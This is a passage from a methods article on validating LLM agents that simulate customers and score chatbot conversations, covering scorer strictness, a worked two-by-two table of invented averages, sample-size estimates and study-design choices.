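Another advantage is that the model separates consistent strictness from random disagreement. In an example with simulated data, the graders' α was below zero because the people scored everything higher than the LLMs did. When Dubois and colleagues subtracted each grader's average strictness, α rose substantially. A developer who saw only the negative α might mistake the difference for random disagreement and discard an agent that needed only a constant correction.

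The interaction between scorer and system matters most to a developer, because agents that are lenient towards one chatbot may choose the wrong chatbot. Dubois and colleagues include this interaction to detect LLMs that favour answers from their own model.

### Reading the two-by-two table

These invented averages are for one system, with every score coming from someone who only read the transcript.

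| | People score | Agents score |
|---|---|---|
| People's conversations | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Agents' conversations | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Each row holds the transcripts fixed and changes only the scorers, so differences within a row show how strict the scorers are. Agents score people's conversations 0.06 lower than people do and agents' conversations 0.10 lower, for an average of 0.08.

Comparing scores down a column isolates the effect of the conversation, because the kind of scorer stays the same and only the transcripts change. People score agents' conversations 0.10 higher than people's, and agents score them 0.06 higher, so agents' conversations score 0.08 higher on average.

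An ordinary validation compares only two of the cells, people scoring people's conversations and agents scoring agents'. Both are 0.70, so the agents seem to match people perfectly:

0.70 − 0.70 = 0.08 (conversation) − 0.08 (strictness) = 0

The interaction is the difference between the two rows, −0.10 − (−0.06) = −0.04. This could be because agents are harder on conversations that other agents held, or because they respond less than people do to any improvement in quality. To tell these apart, the researcher can look only at the conversations that people held. If agents also give too little credit to the better ones there, the second explanation is more likely.

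The table also shows that these agents need to leave out details and make mistakes as customers do, and to mark more generously. If a developer changed only the marking, the agents would overrate the chatbot.

The two comparisons need different amounts of data. Assume that half the variance in people's and agents' scores comes from the conversation and half from the marking, and that the true difference is zero. Strictness is the cheaper one to measure, because a person and an agent score the same transcript and its quality cancels out. To have an 80% chance of showing that strictness differs by less than 0.05, the study needs

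n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.178² / 2 + 0.127² / 2) / 0.05² ≈ 82 transcripts

with one human and one agent score each. For the conversation, nothing cancels. With one human score per transcript, the same target takes about 191 transcripts from people and 191 from agents. With three human scores each, it takes about 119 of each kind, or some 714 human readings in all. If a reading takes four minutes, that is about 48 hours of work. These figures ignore the fact that each person would score many transcripts, so a real study would need somewhat more.

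### What to decide before collecting data

*The systems.* The study should include at least three chatbots whose order of quality is already known, such as the current version, a much older one and one the researcher has deliberately impaired. If people can't tell the impaired version from the current one, agreement between people and agents means little. The researcher also needs several systems to estimate whether agents' strictness changes from one system to another. With 40 transcripts of each kind per system, and three human scores and one agent score per transcript, the 90% interval for a change in strictness between two systems would be about ±0.03, under the same assumptions as before.

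*The margins.* Strictness, conversation and the change in strictness between systems each need their own margin, in points on the rating scale. Dubois and colleagues suggest defining a range of differences too small to matter, and mention 0.1 standard deviations either way as a common choice. With people's standard deviation of 0.178, that would be 0.018 points, much stricter than the 0.05 that Jung and Na used. A developer choosing between versions that differ by 0.03 needs a margin close to 0.018.

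*The unit of analysis.* The researcher should decide in advance how the statistical model will account for scores that share a person, agent or transcript, because treating every score as independent would make the margins much easier to meet.

*Repeat sessions.* Some people and some agents should do the same task twice with the same system, and some scorers should score the same transcript twice, a few weeks apart. Rescoring shows how much a person's marks vary when the transcript stays the same. Without it, we can't distinguish a careless scorer from an unusual but consistent one. Repeat conversations also show how much the chatbot's randomness adds to the variation.

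The minimum agreement among human raters is an α of 0.2. If their α on the transcripts is lower, the researcher should improve the scoring guide and try again before testing any agent.

### What a reader of the transcript misses

The last requirement may be hard to meet. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read each of 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying. Their kappa was only 0.189, or 0.304 without ties. LLM judges agreed with these people more than the people agreed with each other (kappa 0.337). But both the people and the LLMs were judging somebody else's satisfaction, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the LLMs judged it accurately.

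A user who scores a conversation live knows things that the transcript doesn't contain. They waited for each reply, typed the same details twice and perhaps tried a suggestion that didn't work. They may have misunderstood a correct answer. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, chatbots often named a relevant condition that the person then left out of their own answer. Someone reading the transcript would give the chatbot credit for the suggestion, although it had not helped the person. But a reader can also notice a false statement that the user believed.

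The design can measure this loss because the people and agents who held the conversations also scored them live. Suppose the people in the table gave their own conversations 0.62, while other people who read the transcripts gave them 0.70, so taking part lowered the score by 0.08. If the agents gave their own conversations 0.69 and other agents who read them gave 0.70, taking part made almost no difference. The live scores then differ by 0.07, although the readers' scores on the same conversations were equal. In this case, better marking of transcripts would not fix the agents, because they lack a customer's impatience.

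The live human score is still the target for a developer who wants to predict what customers will think. The transcript scores explain why the agents' scores differ from it, or why they match it for the wrong reasons.
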